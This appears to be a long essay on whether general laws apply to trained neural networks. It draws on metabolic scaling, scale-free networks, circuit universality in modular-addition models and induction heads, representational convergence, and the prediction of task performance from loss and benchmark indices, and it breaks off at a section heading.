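A mammal ten times heavier has ten times the blood but only 5.6 times the capillaries, because more of its blood travels through longer vessels. Like renormalisation, the derivation explains why most details don't matter. A whale and a shrew differ in many ways, but they should follow the same law if both have branching networks of this kind.

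Kleiber's own estimate was 0.74, which he rounded to 3/4, according to Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*. Altmann plots 1,006 mammal species and finds that the points scatter widely around both the 2/3 and 3/4 lines. The 3/4 law seems to fit large animals better, while the insect-eaters lie closer to 2/3. About half the species are rodents, so a simple fit mostly describes small animals, and closely related species aren't independent evidence. Across 24 datasets on birds and mammals, the fitted exponent ranges from 0.65 to 0.96, so an animal with ten times the mass would use between 4.5 and 9.1 times the energy. A 2007 analysis of 127 exponents, which Altmann quotes, concluded that there is "no universal metabolic allometry".

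Van Savage, Eric Deeds and Walter Fontana showed in 2008 that the derivation gives an exponent of exactly 3/4 only for an infinitely large network. For mammals of realistic sizes, it gives a higher exponent, which fits the data less well.

Every exponent in that range is below 1, so biologists can still say with some confidence that heavier animals use less energy per gram. This weaker law rules out far fewer results than Kleiber's. Kleiber's law was testable because it gave a specific exponent, 3/4, but the evidence doesn't clearly support that exponent.

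### Scale-free networks

In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported that some very different networks share a pattern in how many links each node, such as a web page or a person, has. The fraction of nodes with k links falls as k^(−α). If α is 2.5, nodes with 1,000 links are about 316 times rarer than nodes with 100, and nodes with 10,000 links are rarer again by the same factor. Such networks are called "scale-free" because this ratio is the same at every scale. Barabási and Albert proposed a simple cause, preferential attachment, which means that new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Many researchers came to regard the pattern as universal.

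In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) tested whether the number of connections per node follows a power law in 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport and social life. They fitted the best power law to the well-connected nodes in each network, checked whether the fit was plausible, and compared it with four other curves. Only 4 per cent of the data sets met their strictest standard, which requires an exponent between 2 and 3 and no better alternative. In 29 per cent, a power law was at least plausible for some of the well-connected nodes. A log-normal curve, which also allows for a few very large values but isn't scale-free, fitted as well or better in 88 per cent.

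Fungal networks made up 28 per cent of the collection, and none had a plausible power law. Leaving them out raises the share of data sets with a plausible power law from 29 to 40 per cent, but the share in the strictest category only from 4 to 5 per cent. The rules for combining evidence had a larger effect on the share in the strictest category. Some data sets produce several lists of link counts, such as one for incoming links and one for outgoing links. If only one list has to qualify, 18 per cent of the data sets reach the strictest category.

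Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues had replied to an earlier version of the paper in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* (2018). They argued that real networks are too messy to follow a pure power law. Even simulated preferential attachment doesn't produce one exactly. They count a network as scale-free if its curve approaches a power law as the number of links grows, whatever its shape before that, and 49 per cent of the undirected networks they studied meet this definition.

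Under the looser definition, a curve can have any shape up to a billion links and still approach a power law beyond that, so no finite network can contradict the law. Voitalov and colleagues say that no statistical test of it is possible. They classify networks by checking whether several estimates of the exponent agree, using a cut-off they call completely arbitrary. They compare the irregularities in real networks to friction, which hides Newton's laws on Earth, but physicists can measure friction separately and allow for it. Altmann makes a similar point about Uranus, whose odd orbit astronomers could explain by the pull of Neptune. The looser definition gives researchers no comparable way to account for a network's irregularities.

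Serafino and colleagues used a method from the study of phase transitions that can produce evidence against a power law. They removed nodes at random to make smaller copies of each network, then checked whether the curves for different sizes matched after rescaling. The curves should match if a network departs from a power law only because it is finite. The method rejects many simulated log-normal networks, but it hardly distinguishes the most widely spread ones from true power laws.

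| Study | Data | Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broido and Clauset | 928 data sets | Strictest | 4% |
| Broido and Clauset | 928 data sets | A power law is plausible for some well-connected nodes | 29% |
| Voitalov and colleagues | Undirected networks among 115 large networks | The curve appears to approach a power law | 49% |
| Serafino and colleagues | 185 networks | Curves match across sizes | 27% strongly, 23% weakly |

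Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, traces the dispute to two meanings of the claim that a network is scale-free. Some researchers mean the network as it is, while others mean what it would become if it kept growing in the same way for ever. The difference affects practical conclusions, such as the well-known result that an infection can spread widely through a scale-free network with an exponent below 3, however weakly contagious it is. Strictly, that result holds only if the network is infinite.

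Even the exponent can depend on how a researcher fits it. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, examined a network of scientists linked by coauthored papers. One search for the best fit kept the 579 best-connected scientists and gave an exponent of 3.02, while a wider search kept only 58 and gave 6.05. Two standard fitting rules were also compared on 3,440 lists of link counts from the collection Broido and Clauset had used. In about one case in ten, the rules disagreed on whether the spread of link counts stays finite as a network grows.

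Statistical tests can also wrongly reject a law if they treat observations as independent when the observations affect each other, as they do in networks. Altmann shows that this can happen even with artificial data that obey the law.

The two sides agree more about particular kinds of network than about networks in general. Broido and Clauset found no social network in their two strictest categories, and 46 of 49 road networks showed no sign of a power law. Serafino and colleagues rejected 69 per cent of social networks and 83 per cent of infrastructure networks. The search for a universal law has led Broido and Clauset to expect different mechanisms in different domains.

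### Predicting patterns and collecting effects

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that people who study complex systems should expect to predict less than physicists do. In *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), he argued that they can often predict what kind of pattern will appear but not the particular events, because nobody can collect all the facts that the events depend on. In his Nobel lecture ten years later, he gave the example of a ball game between evenly matched players. Someone who knew the state of every player's attention, lungs and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result. Nobody will ever know all this, but a spectator who knows the rules can still tell which kinds of play to expect and which to rule out.

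Predictions like these can be proved wrong. Hayek pointed out that the theory of evolution doesn't predict which species will appear next, but a horse giving birth to a winged foal would contradict it. He accepted that such theories rule out less than those of physics. Theorists can easily abuse his distinction, though, by claiming whenever a prediction fails that they meant only the general pattern. They can prevent this by stating beforehand how often the pattern should hold.

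Researchers with full access to a neural network can get the kind of facts about it that an economist lacks about an economy, but the hospital still lacks facts about patients who haven't arrived yet. Many of the predictions it could use are patterns in Hayek's sense, such as the prediction from *Embers of Autoregression* that a model will make more mistakes with unusual doses than with standard ones. The hospital could plan extra checks for unusual doses without knowing which patient the model will get wrong.

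In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), Allen Newell, a founder of both AI and cognitive psychology, listed dozens of effects that psychologists had found in good experiments. Psychologists tried to explain these effects by settling either/or questions, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. Newell doubted that the answers to such narrow questions would ever add up to a general theory of the mind. He also warned against averaging over people who do the same task by different methods, since the average may not describe any of them.

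He recommended building complete models of how a person does a task, and then single models that do many tasks. He followed this advice with Soar, a program intended as a unified theory of human thought. Psychologists never agreed on Soar or any of its rivals as the theory of their field. His complaint was fair, but his remedy has had limited success, and psychologists have made good use of many of the separate effects.

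The study of AI behaviour has a similar list of effects, including emergent misalignment and models' ability to recognise when they are being tested. The persona theory is an attempt to explain some of these effects together. A defender of local theories can reply that knowing about an effect is useful without a general theory if people know when the effect occurs, but Newell argued that experiments on separate effects often don't establish when they occur.

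### Is there a science of complex systems?

Complexity science is the obvious place to look for laws that complex systems might share, because its researchers study economies, ecosystems, brains and cities with much the same mathematics. In *What is a complex system?* (2013), James Ladyman, James Lambert and Karoline Wiesner asked what these systems have in common. They found no agreed definition, and argued that several of the usual criteria are too vague to use or apply equally well to simple systems. They proposed some necessary conditions of their own, but conceded that a system might meet all of them without being complex.

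In *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, Oliver Habryka and Nora Ammann debated whether the field has produced enough results. Ammann argued that its researchers share methods rather than a subject, and that the same methods can reveal principles common to, say, organisms and cities. Habryka liked the idea of a field built on methods, but asked "Where are the wins?" He looked up one candidate, an index that predicts countries' economic growth from the complexity of their economies. He first suspected it was fake, but his opinion of it improved when he found no good refutation. Ammann conceded that there were fewer visible successes than she would have expected, but added that other fields may absorb the successes, so that people stop crediting them to complexity science.

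Her explanation is plausible, but it makes the field's record hard to judge. Shared tools are also weaker evidence than shared laws, because people can use the same statistics on earthquakes and novels even if the two have nothing else in common. Altmann quotes a warning, which also applies here, that there are so many ways to derive Zipf's law of word frequencies that deriving it is very weak evidence for any particular theory.

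David Krakauer, who heads the Santa Fe Institute, a leading centre for this research, defines a complex system more clearly, as one that contains a representation of the world it lives in. Brains and economies qualify, and trained networks presumably do too. Hurricanes and boiling water don't, so on this definition the most successful general laws describe systems that aren't complex.

This might matter partly because a system that represents the world can respond to theories about itself. Ammann argued that economists' theories change the economy they describe. Habryka thought the effect was usually small, but acknowledged that Moore's law may have held so well partly because chip makers used it to set their targets. Language models are exposed to the same effect because their training text includes writing about AI. Tice and colleagues found that such writing can change how the resulting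 assistant behaves.

### Which of these features trained networks have

The laws of phase transitions were more successful than the others partly because experimenters could control the conditions. They can bring a fluid as close to its critical point as their equipment allows, but biologists can't vary an animal's size that freely, and network researchers can't make the internet grow indefinitely. Physicists also agreed on how to measure density, while network researchers disagreed about what counts as scale-free. Most importantly, physicists could explain why the differences between materials stop mattering near the critical point, and they used that explanation to predict values that experiments confirmed.

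Training has many of these advantages. An engineer can set a network's width and learning rate as freely as a physicist sets a temperature, and nobody disputes how to calculate the loss. The calculations behind μP show why the exact width stops mattering once a network is wide enough, so they come closest to what Batterman asked for. Neural scaling laws are more like Kleiber's law, since both have a regular curve and fitted exponents but no derivation that most researchers accept.

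Behaviour has fewer measurable quantities. Researchers disagree about how to measure coherence, as the dispute over *The Hot Mess of AI* showed, and nobody has a simple measure of how closely a discharge letter resembles the training data. The parts of a trained network also aren't interchangeable. Swapping two xenon atoms changes nothing, but training gives different parts of a network different functions, and a model's knowledge of one drug interaction may depend on a small fraction of its parameters. Renormalisation averages such differences away, so it would suit a law about a network's total error much better than a law about which drug interactions the model will miss.

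## Whether separately trained networks share the same mechanisms

People who study the mechanisms inside neural networks would like to learn about one network by examining another, as physicists can with water and xenon near their critical points. Training starts from random parameters, so two networks of the same design end up with different parameters even if they learn from the same data. If they still solve problems in the same way, working out how one model reads a dosage table teaches researchers something about many models. If their methods are unrelated, each network needs its own theory, and the hospital would have to start again whenever its vendor released a new version.

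### The universality hypothesis

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", where a circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out some computation. In four image classifiers with different architectures, they found curve detectors, which are neurons that respond to a curve at a particular angle. The same four classifiers had neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other, which probably help to find the edges of objects. They also saw a couple of these simple features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects.

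Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. Two neurons in different networks can respond to the same pictures for different reasons. For example, one might detect fur and the other the shape of a dog's body. To establish universality, researchers would have to show that many models form the same features, not merely correlated features, and then that the connections between those features have the same structure.

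They deliberately offered the hypothesis as speculation and didn't say how many exceptions would refute it. A strict version would be refuted by two networks that do the same task equally well using different mechanisms. Refuting a looser version, in which most networks share most mechanisms, would require counting how often networks share them.

The answer affects what kind of research is worth doing. If the strict version is true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in each new model. Olah and colleagues thought that if the hypothesis is mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few models that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year". They also thought it possible that only some lessons would carry over between models.

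### Adding on a clock face

Image classifiers are too complicated to check every feature, so researchers looked for a task small enough to understand completely. Many chose modular addition, which is how people add hours: three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In the experiments the clock often has 59 hours, so there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums. The networks train on some of the sums and then answer the rest correctly, so they can't simply have memorised the answers.

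In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reported that a small transformer had taught itself to do this with trigonometry. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe the method step by step. The network first places every number on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, neighbouring hours are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are 0.5 and −0.87 for 10, and 0 and 1 for 3. It then combines them using two identities from school mathematics:

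$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b = 0.5 \times 0 - (-0.87) \times 1 = 0.87$$

$$\sin(a+b) = \sin a \cos b + \cos a \sin b = (-0.87) \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$$

The angle with this cosine and sine is 30°, which is 1 o'clock. Finally, the network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the result, and outputs the answer with the highest score. The number 1 scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

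Nobody gave the network these formulas. If every network trained on this task discovered them, the task would be a good example of universality.

### The pizza algorithm

The clock method requires the network to multiply one input by the other, and a transformer can do this with its attention mechanism, which sets how much each token affects the others. Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks with the attention fixed to weight both numbers equally. These networks also got every sum right and placed the numbers on circles, but they used the circles differently.

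The network averages the two points instead of adding their angles, which gives the midpoint of the straight line between them. For 10 and 3 the midpoint is at (0.25, 0.07), in the direction of 15°, half the angle of the correct answer. The midpoint for 12 and 1 is also at 15°, but much further from the centre. For 5 and 8 it is at 195°, in exactly the opposite direction. All these pairs add up to 1 o'clock, and all their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to, which divides the disc into slices. It can do this by taking absolute values, without multiplying inputs, and the simple nonlinear units in most networks can do that easily.

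The two methods give different scores. If a, b and c are the angles of the two inputs and a possible answer,

$$\text{clock score} = \cos(a+b-c), \qquad \text{pizza score} = \left|\cos\tfrac{a-b}{2}\right| \cos(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is 0.97 for 12 and 1 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3, so the network favours the right answer less strongly for 10 and 3. Numbers directly opposite each other on the clock, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, have their midpoint at the centre. The network can't distinguish these two pairs from the midpoint alone, although their sums are 8 and 10.

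On a clock with 59 hours, many pairs of numbers are nearly opposite, though none are exactly so. The networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that two numbers on opposite sides of one circle may be closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right, while a clock network got them all right.

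They also confirmed the difference by comparing both formulas with the pizza network's scores. On single circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. They built networks between the two designs by gradually increasing the role of attention. The networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp boundary, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Some networks near the boundary may have used both methods at once.

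This seemed to refute the strict hypothesis, since the networks learned the same sums and were equally accurate. Most networks in the study didn't fit either method neatly. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, placed the numbers on nearly perfect circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these arrangements unexplained.

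Bilal Chughtai and colleagues also proposed a general account, extending the clock idea into one algorithm for a family of mathematical tasks that includes reordering lists. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on reordering under the same conditions and found that the networks used a different method.

### One algorithm at a higher level

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) replied that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders.

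The earlier example, 10 + 3 on the 12-hour clock, can also be solved using remainders. When divided by 3, the two numbers leave remainders of 1 and 0, which add up to 1, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. When divided by 4, they leave 2 and 3, which add up to 5. Since 5 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, the answer must be 1, 5 or 9. The answer is 1, the only number on both lists.

This doesn't work on a 59-hour clock, which has no smaller clocks inside it because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks still do something similar. As the input goes round a circle, a neuron's response rises and falls like a wave, so the neuron is active for numbers close together on that circle. Each circle has the numbers in a different order, so each rules out different wrong answers. On any single circle, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.994, so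 a little noise could reverse them. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks used circles on which consecutive numbers are 3, 17 and 44 places apart. When the clock scores from all three are added, the right answer gets 3 and the best wrong answer gets 1.94.

The plan leads to a prediction about how many circles a network needs. Suppose a clock has n hours and a network picks m circles at random. McCracken and colleagues proved that the right answer will beat every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

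$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

Four circles are enough on a 59-hour clock to give an even chance (ρ = 0.5) of a margin of one tenth of the highest possible score (δ = 0.1). A 5,900-hour clock needs only eight. The number of circles needed should therefore grow slowly, with the logarithm of n. Clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention all followed this pattern closely on clocks of very different sizes.

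Networks with one hidden layer are a known exception if they receive the numbers in a fixed code instead of learning where to place them. They use about half as many frequencies as there are hours, which would be 29 for a clock with 59. The number drops sharply if the network gets a second layer or learns its own placement, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. They conjecture that networks trained on any task in the wider mathematical family follow the same plan. Their evidence so far comes only from modular addition and Stander's work on reordering, and they haven't tested the tasks between these two extremes.

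### What the abstract plan still rules out

Whether two networks share a mechanism depends on how much detail the description includes. If it includes only inputs and outputs, all networks that get every sum right match, but that match isn't evidence of a shared mechanism. If it includes every parameter, two training runs practically never match.

| Level of description | Do clock and pizza networks match? | What would contradict the description |
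|---|---|---|
| The answers | Yes | A wrong sum |
| The approximate remainder plan | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues | Neurons that respond to haphazard sets of numbers, or a multi-layer network whose number of circles grows in proportion to n |
| The way the network combines two points on a circle | No, according to Zhong and colleagues | For the pizza, scores as strong for opposite pairs as for neighbouring ones |
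| The individual parameters | No | Any other parameter values |

The abstract plan is still testable, since it would be wrong about a network that had stored all 3,481 answers separately. But unlike the pizza description, it doesn't imply which sums a network is most likely to get wrong. Somebody relying on one of these networks would want to know that it was weak on near-opposite numbers, and a description general enough to cover both methods leaves out this kind of information. Similarly, all language models may match a drug to its dose in roughly the same way at some abstract level, but the hospital would still need the details to know whether a particular model mismatches them when a table runs over two pages.

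Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that clock and pizza networks are nearly the same at the more detailed level too. They examined 703 networks of four designs, along with a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In the first layer after attention, the published clock network's activity formed a flat disc, like the pizza network's, with over 99 per cent of the variation in two dimensions. A network that had already added the angles should have produced a circle instead.

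Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also proved that the clock's pattern can't arise in that layer if the neurons respond in simple waves and treat the two inputs alike. Because nearly all their networks met these conditions, they conclude that training doesn't naturally produce the clock. One ordinary network with a true clock in that layer would contradict this conclusion.

One of the four designs, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of averaged or added, behaved differently. Its activity formed the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a flattened projection of the doughnut, and suggest that networks may all learn either one universal shape or a projection of it. This is a weaker form of universality, because a projection can lose information that the original shape keeps, and here it loses the difference between opposite pairs.

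The evidence that the first layers are alike is strong, though it comes from several of the people who proposed the abstract plan. Zhong and colleagues had also measured how strongly each network favours the right answer for different pairs of inputs. This depended much less on the distance between the inputs in their clock network than in their pizza network. Two networks can have the same shape in their internal activity and still differ in this respect. All of this work concerns one piece of arithmetic, which mathematicians have understood for centuries. After several years of study, researchers still disagree about what small networks do with it, so it would be surprising if the mechanisms of large language models were easier to compare.

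### Five ways two circuits can correspond

Even saying where a mechanism is in a language model can be difficult. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads in an arbitrary order, so there is no reason to expect the first head in layer 3 to do the same job in two models. Trott therefore distinguishes five ways in which two circuits can correspond, following biologists, who compare brain cells by properties such as their function, their connections and when they are active.

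His best example is the induction head. Suppose a letter mentions "Dr Okafor" and, a page later, the word "Dr" appears again. An induction head finds what followed the earlier "Dr" and makes "Okafor" a more likely continuation. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token and so records that "Okafor" came straight after "Dr". Catherine Olsson and colleagues described these circuits in 2022.

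| Kind of correspondence | What two models would share | Do induction heads show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A component that does the same job | Yes, in models of various sizes |
| Positional | The same layer, or the same relative depth | Yes, roughly the same relative depth |
| Developmental | The point in training when the component appears | Yes |
| Relational | The way the component works with others | Yes, with a previous-token head |
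| Configurational | A similar geometric arrangement of parameters or activity | Trott cites no evidence |

Induction heads are probably the strongest case for universality in language models. They suit the training task unusually well, because text repeats itself and detecting repetition helps a model predict the next token. Trott thinks researchers should look for other universal mechanisms among those that help with the task as directly. By this reasoning, a circuit for a rarer skill, such as checking a dose against a patient's weight, would be much less promising. Researchers still disagree, though, about how much induction heads contribute to a model's broader ability to learn a new task from examples in its prompt.

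### Previous-token heads in 36 small models

Trott then tested two kinds of correspondence, developmental and positional, on the simpler of the two heads. He used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. He chose four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and nine training runs of each size, each started with a different random seed. All 36 models learned from the same data. At 16 points in each model's training, he gave it sentences from ten short stories and measured what share of each head's attention went from a token to the one immediately before it.

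In nearly every model, a head that specialised in attending to the previous token appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after the model had read about 2 billion of its 300 billion tokens. Across all sizes and seeds, a single curve that depended only on the training step accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the strongest head's attention to the previous token. Over training, this attention had an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between two models of different sizes.

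The curves could still differ in real ways despite a figure like 0.95, because any set of curves that all rise once at about the same time would fit a single curve well. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more steeply, and the heads ended up directing more of their attention to the previous token. The curves of two larger models also resembled each other more closely than those of two smaller ones.

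The position of the strongest head was less regular. In the smallest models, it sometimes formed in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4, although the models differed only in their random starting numbers. Across sizes, it tended somewhat towards the middle layers, but its position in one model didn't reliably predict its position in another.

Trott deliberately chose an easy case, reasoning that findings that didn't generalise here would be unlikely to generalise anywhere. His largest model is tiny compared with the systems people now use, and attending to the previous token is about the simplest thing an attention head can do. He also measured only where the heads attended, not how this affected the models' predictions. Every model learned from the same text, so the shared timing may reflect the data as much as anything about transformers. Tigges and colleagues (2024) found similar timing for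 several more complicated circuits, but they also used Pythia models.

Trott argues that even once automated tools can map the circuits of each new model, people will still need a theory to make sense of thousands of maps and to say which models resemble each other and in what respects. This answers a defender of local theories who might say that shared mechanisms won't matter by then, since nobody will need to infer anything from older models. Trott is right about science, though the hospital might be content with a good map of its own model.

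### Whether networks represent things alike

Comparing circuits is slow because researchers have to find them first. Comparing representations, the lists of numbers by which a network encodes each input at a given layer, is easier. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reported that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between their representations of the same things become more alike. For example, if a vision model's numbers for a photograph of a tabby are close to its numbers for a photograph of a lion, a language model's numbers for the two captions should also be close. Huh and colleagues suggested that networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, and named their hypothesis after Plato's idea of a perfect reality behind appearances.

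If they are right, large models might well share mechanisms too, and a general theory would become more plausible as models improve. The curves of Trott's larger models match each other more closely, which is consistent with this.

There are many ways to measure agreement, however. Global measures compare the distances between all the inputs, while local measures compare only each input's nearest neighbours. One local measure takes a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model, and counts how many are the same. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the choice of measure makes a large difference, because chance alone can raise the scores of bigger models.

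Chance can make larger models look more alike in two ways. Larger models use longer lists of numbers to represent each example, up to eight times as long as the number of examples in this comparison, and at that length a global measure will show some similarity even between unrelated data. Larger models also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 48 give 2,304, so the best match will be higher even if all the matches are accidental. Local measures are much less sensitive to the length of the lists. With 1,024 examples, two unrelated models should share about 1 per cent of each example's ten nearest neighbours, however long the lists are.

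Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, then repeating the whole comparison many times. This shows how high a score chance can produce. They took a threshold τ that chance would rarely exceed and rescaled the real score s, where 1 is a perfect match:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

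For instance, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if the threshold is 0.4, and 0 if the threshold is 0.5 or more.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, and calculated how closely each measure's scores followed the language models' ability.

| Measure | Type | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Global | 0.86 | 0.45 |
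| Procrustes distance | Global | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | Local | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

After the correction, the global scores no longer rose systematically with size, but the local agreement remained. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared video models with language models. The local agreement covered only which inputs are neighbours, not how far apart they are, so the researchers proposed a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods.

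The Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one but not the reverse, so the Aristotelian hypothesis, which is newer, has less empirical content in Popper's sense. For example, two networks that place the same inputs next to each other but at entirely different distances would contradict the Platonic hypothesis but not the Aristotelian one. Researchers kept the claim universal by weakening it, as they did in the dispute over modular addition.

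Whether networks converge globally is still an open question. Gröger and colleagues found little evidence that they do, but don't claim to have disproved it, and can't yet explain why networks would converge locally but not globally. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes another measure, from You and colleagues (2026), which connects all the inputs by the shortest possible set of links and checks whether the links are the same for two models. By this measure, larger models are more similar in overall structure. The trend is weaker if the links must also have nearly the same lengths, which fits the finding that models are more similar in which inputs are neighbors than in the distances between inputs.

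Agreement alone also wouldn't show that the networks have discovered how the world is organised, since they may agree because they learned from similar data with similar objectives. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) criticises the inference from similar representations to a single underlying reality, and argues that researchers need to look at how a network uses a representation in a task before deciding what it represents.

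That advice also matters for mechanisms. Clock and pizza networks both begin by placing the numbers on circles, so at that stage each number could have the same neighbours in both networks. This match wouldn't show how either network then adds the numbers. Similarly, two language models could represent the same discharge letters as similar but differ in whether they detect the allergy.

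## Whether general measures predict performance on a particular task

Someone can try to predict how well a model will do a particular task from a general measure, such as its loss or its average score on many tests, without looking inside the model. If this worked well, the hospital could estimate a new model's reliability on discharge letters from figures that already exist.

### From loss to task scores

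Developers can forecast a large model's loss before they train it, but customers care about how well it performs tasks. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues asked why researchers have had much less success predicting particular abilities than predicting loss.

Part of the difficulty comes from how people score tasks. The loss on a right answer depends only on the probability the model gives that answer, whereas a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. Suppose a question has four options. A small model gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, with the right answer first, and a larger model gives them 0.40, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05. The loss on the right answer falls from 1.20 to 0.92, but the larger model picks a wrong option.

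A score can also jump while the loss falls steadily. If a model must get ten tokens in a row right and has probability p of getting each one, it succeeds with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 increases its success rate from 0.1 to 11 per cent, and raising it to 0.95 gives 60 per cent. Someone who tested only a small model with p = 0.5 might conclude that models can't do the task at all.

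Task scores can change irregularly as models get larger. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), using a finer measure, such as the probability of the right answer, reduces this irregularity but doesn't remove it. On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, and on others scores fall with size and then rise again.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely fit a simple linear trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could also alter the trend completely. Tasks that fit a straight line poorly might still be predictable if their scores follow some other regular curve, but a forecaster has to know in advance which tasks follow which curve. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to find the conditions under which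 scaling laws work.

*Small-Scale Experiments* cites an earlier result with such a condition. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that a model's loss corresponds to its abilities as long as the pre-training data stay the same, even if developers change the model's size, training settings, architecture, or way of splitting text into tokens. A developer can check whether the data are the same, but the hospital usually can't, because it doesn't know what text its vendor used and has no reason to think that two vendors used the same text. The correspondence also concerns pre-training, so the hospital can't use it to learn how later training changed the model.

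### One score for every benchmark

Another approach is to combine many test results into one number. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in its Capabilities Index, using a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes. It comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who had taken different tests. In its usual form, the chance of success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty:

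$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(A - D)}}$$

A is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, and s sets how sharply the success rate changes with the gap between A and D. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Nobody knows A or D beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that best fit all the recorded scores at once.

No model has to take every test. If one model has taken an old benchmark A and a newer benchmark B, and another has taken B and an even newer benchmark C, their scores on B put all three benchmarks on the same scale. Epoch can therefore compare models from different years, even though people stop using a benchmark once models get nearly everything right. Models' estimated ability has risen roughly in a straight line over time, although the calculation uses no information about dates or computing power.

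The scale of Epoch's index is a convention, like degrees Celsius. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). The index's benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing, and agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. *Frontier Lag* used the index to study how academic papers evaluate AI, then repeated the analysis with a rival index, which covered 55 per cent of the papers. Two of the main effects kept the same direction, so the choice of index may not matter much for broad comparisons.

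A single number can summarise so many tests only because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain these correlations. Ilić and Gignac found one general factor in language models' scores. A few months earlier, Burnell and colleagues had used the same kind of analysis and found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) argue from this disagreement that such factors depend on which models are studied, and may change when new models are added.

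A common factor also needn't be an ability inside any model. Developers who spend more on training tend to improve most skills at once, and this alone would make the scores rise together. The factor describes how models differ, so it is more useful for choosing between them than for identifying the strengths and weaknesses of any one model.

Even a strong correlation can leave sizable prediction errors. Suppose overall ability correlates at 0.8 with accuracy on discharge letters, and accuracy varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Predictions from the overall score will then have a typical error of 6 percentage points. If the hospital considers only strong models, whose overall abilities vary a third as much, the correlation within that group drops to about 0.4. The overall score would be good for ruling out weak models but not much help in choosing among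 the strong ones.

The hospital also couldn't use the index on its letters straight away, because nobody can place a test on the scale until some models have taken it. It could write a test based on its own letters, run several models that already have index scores, and use the results to estimate the test's difficulty. Combining the general measure with local data in this way would let the hospital predict the next model's average score, but not which letters the model would get wrong.

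### The length of a task

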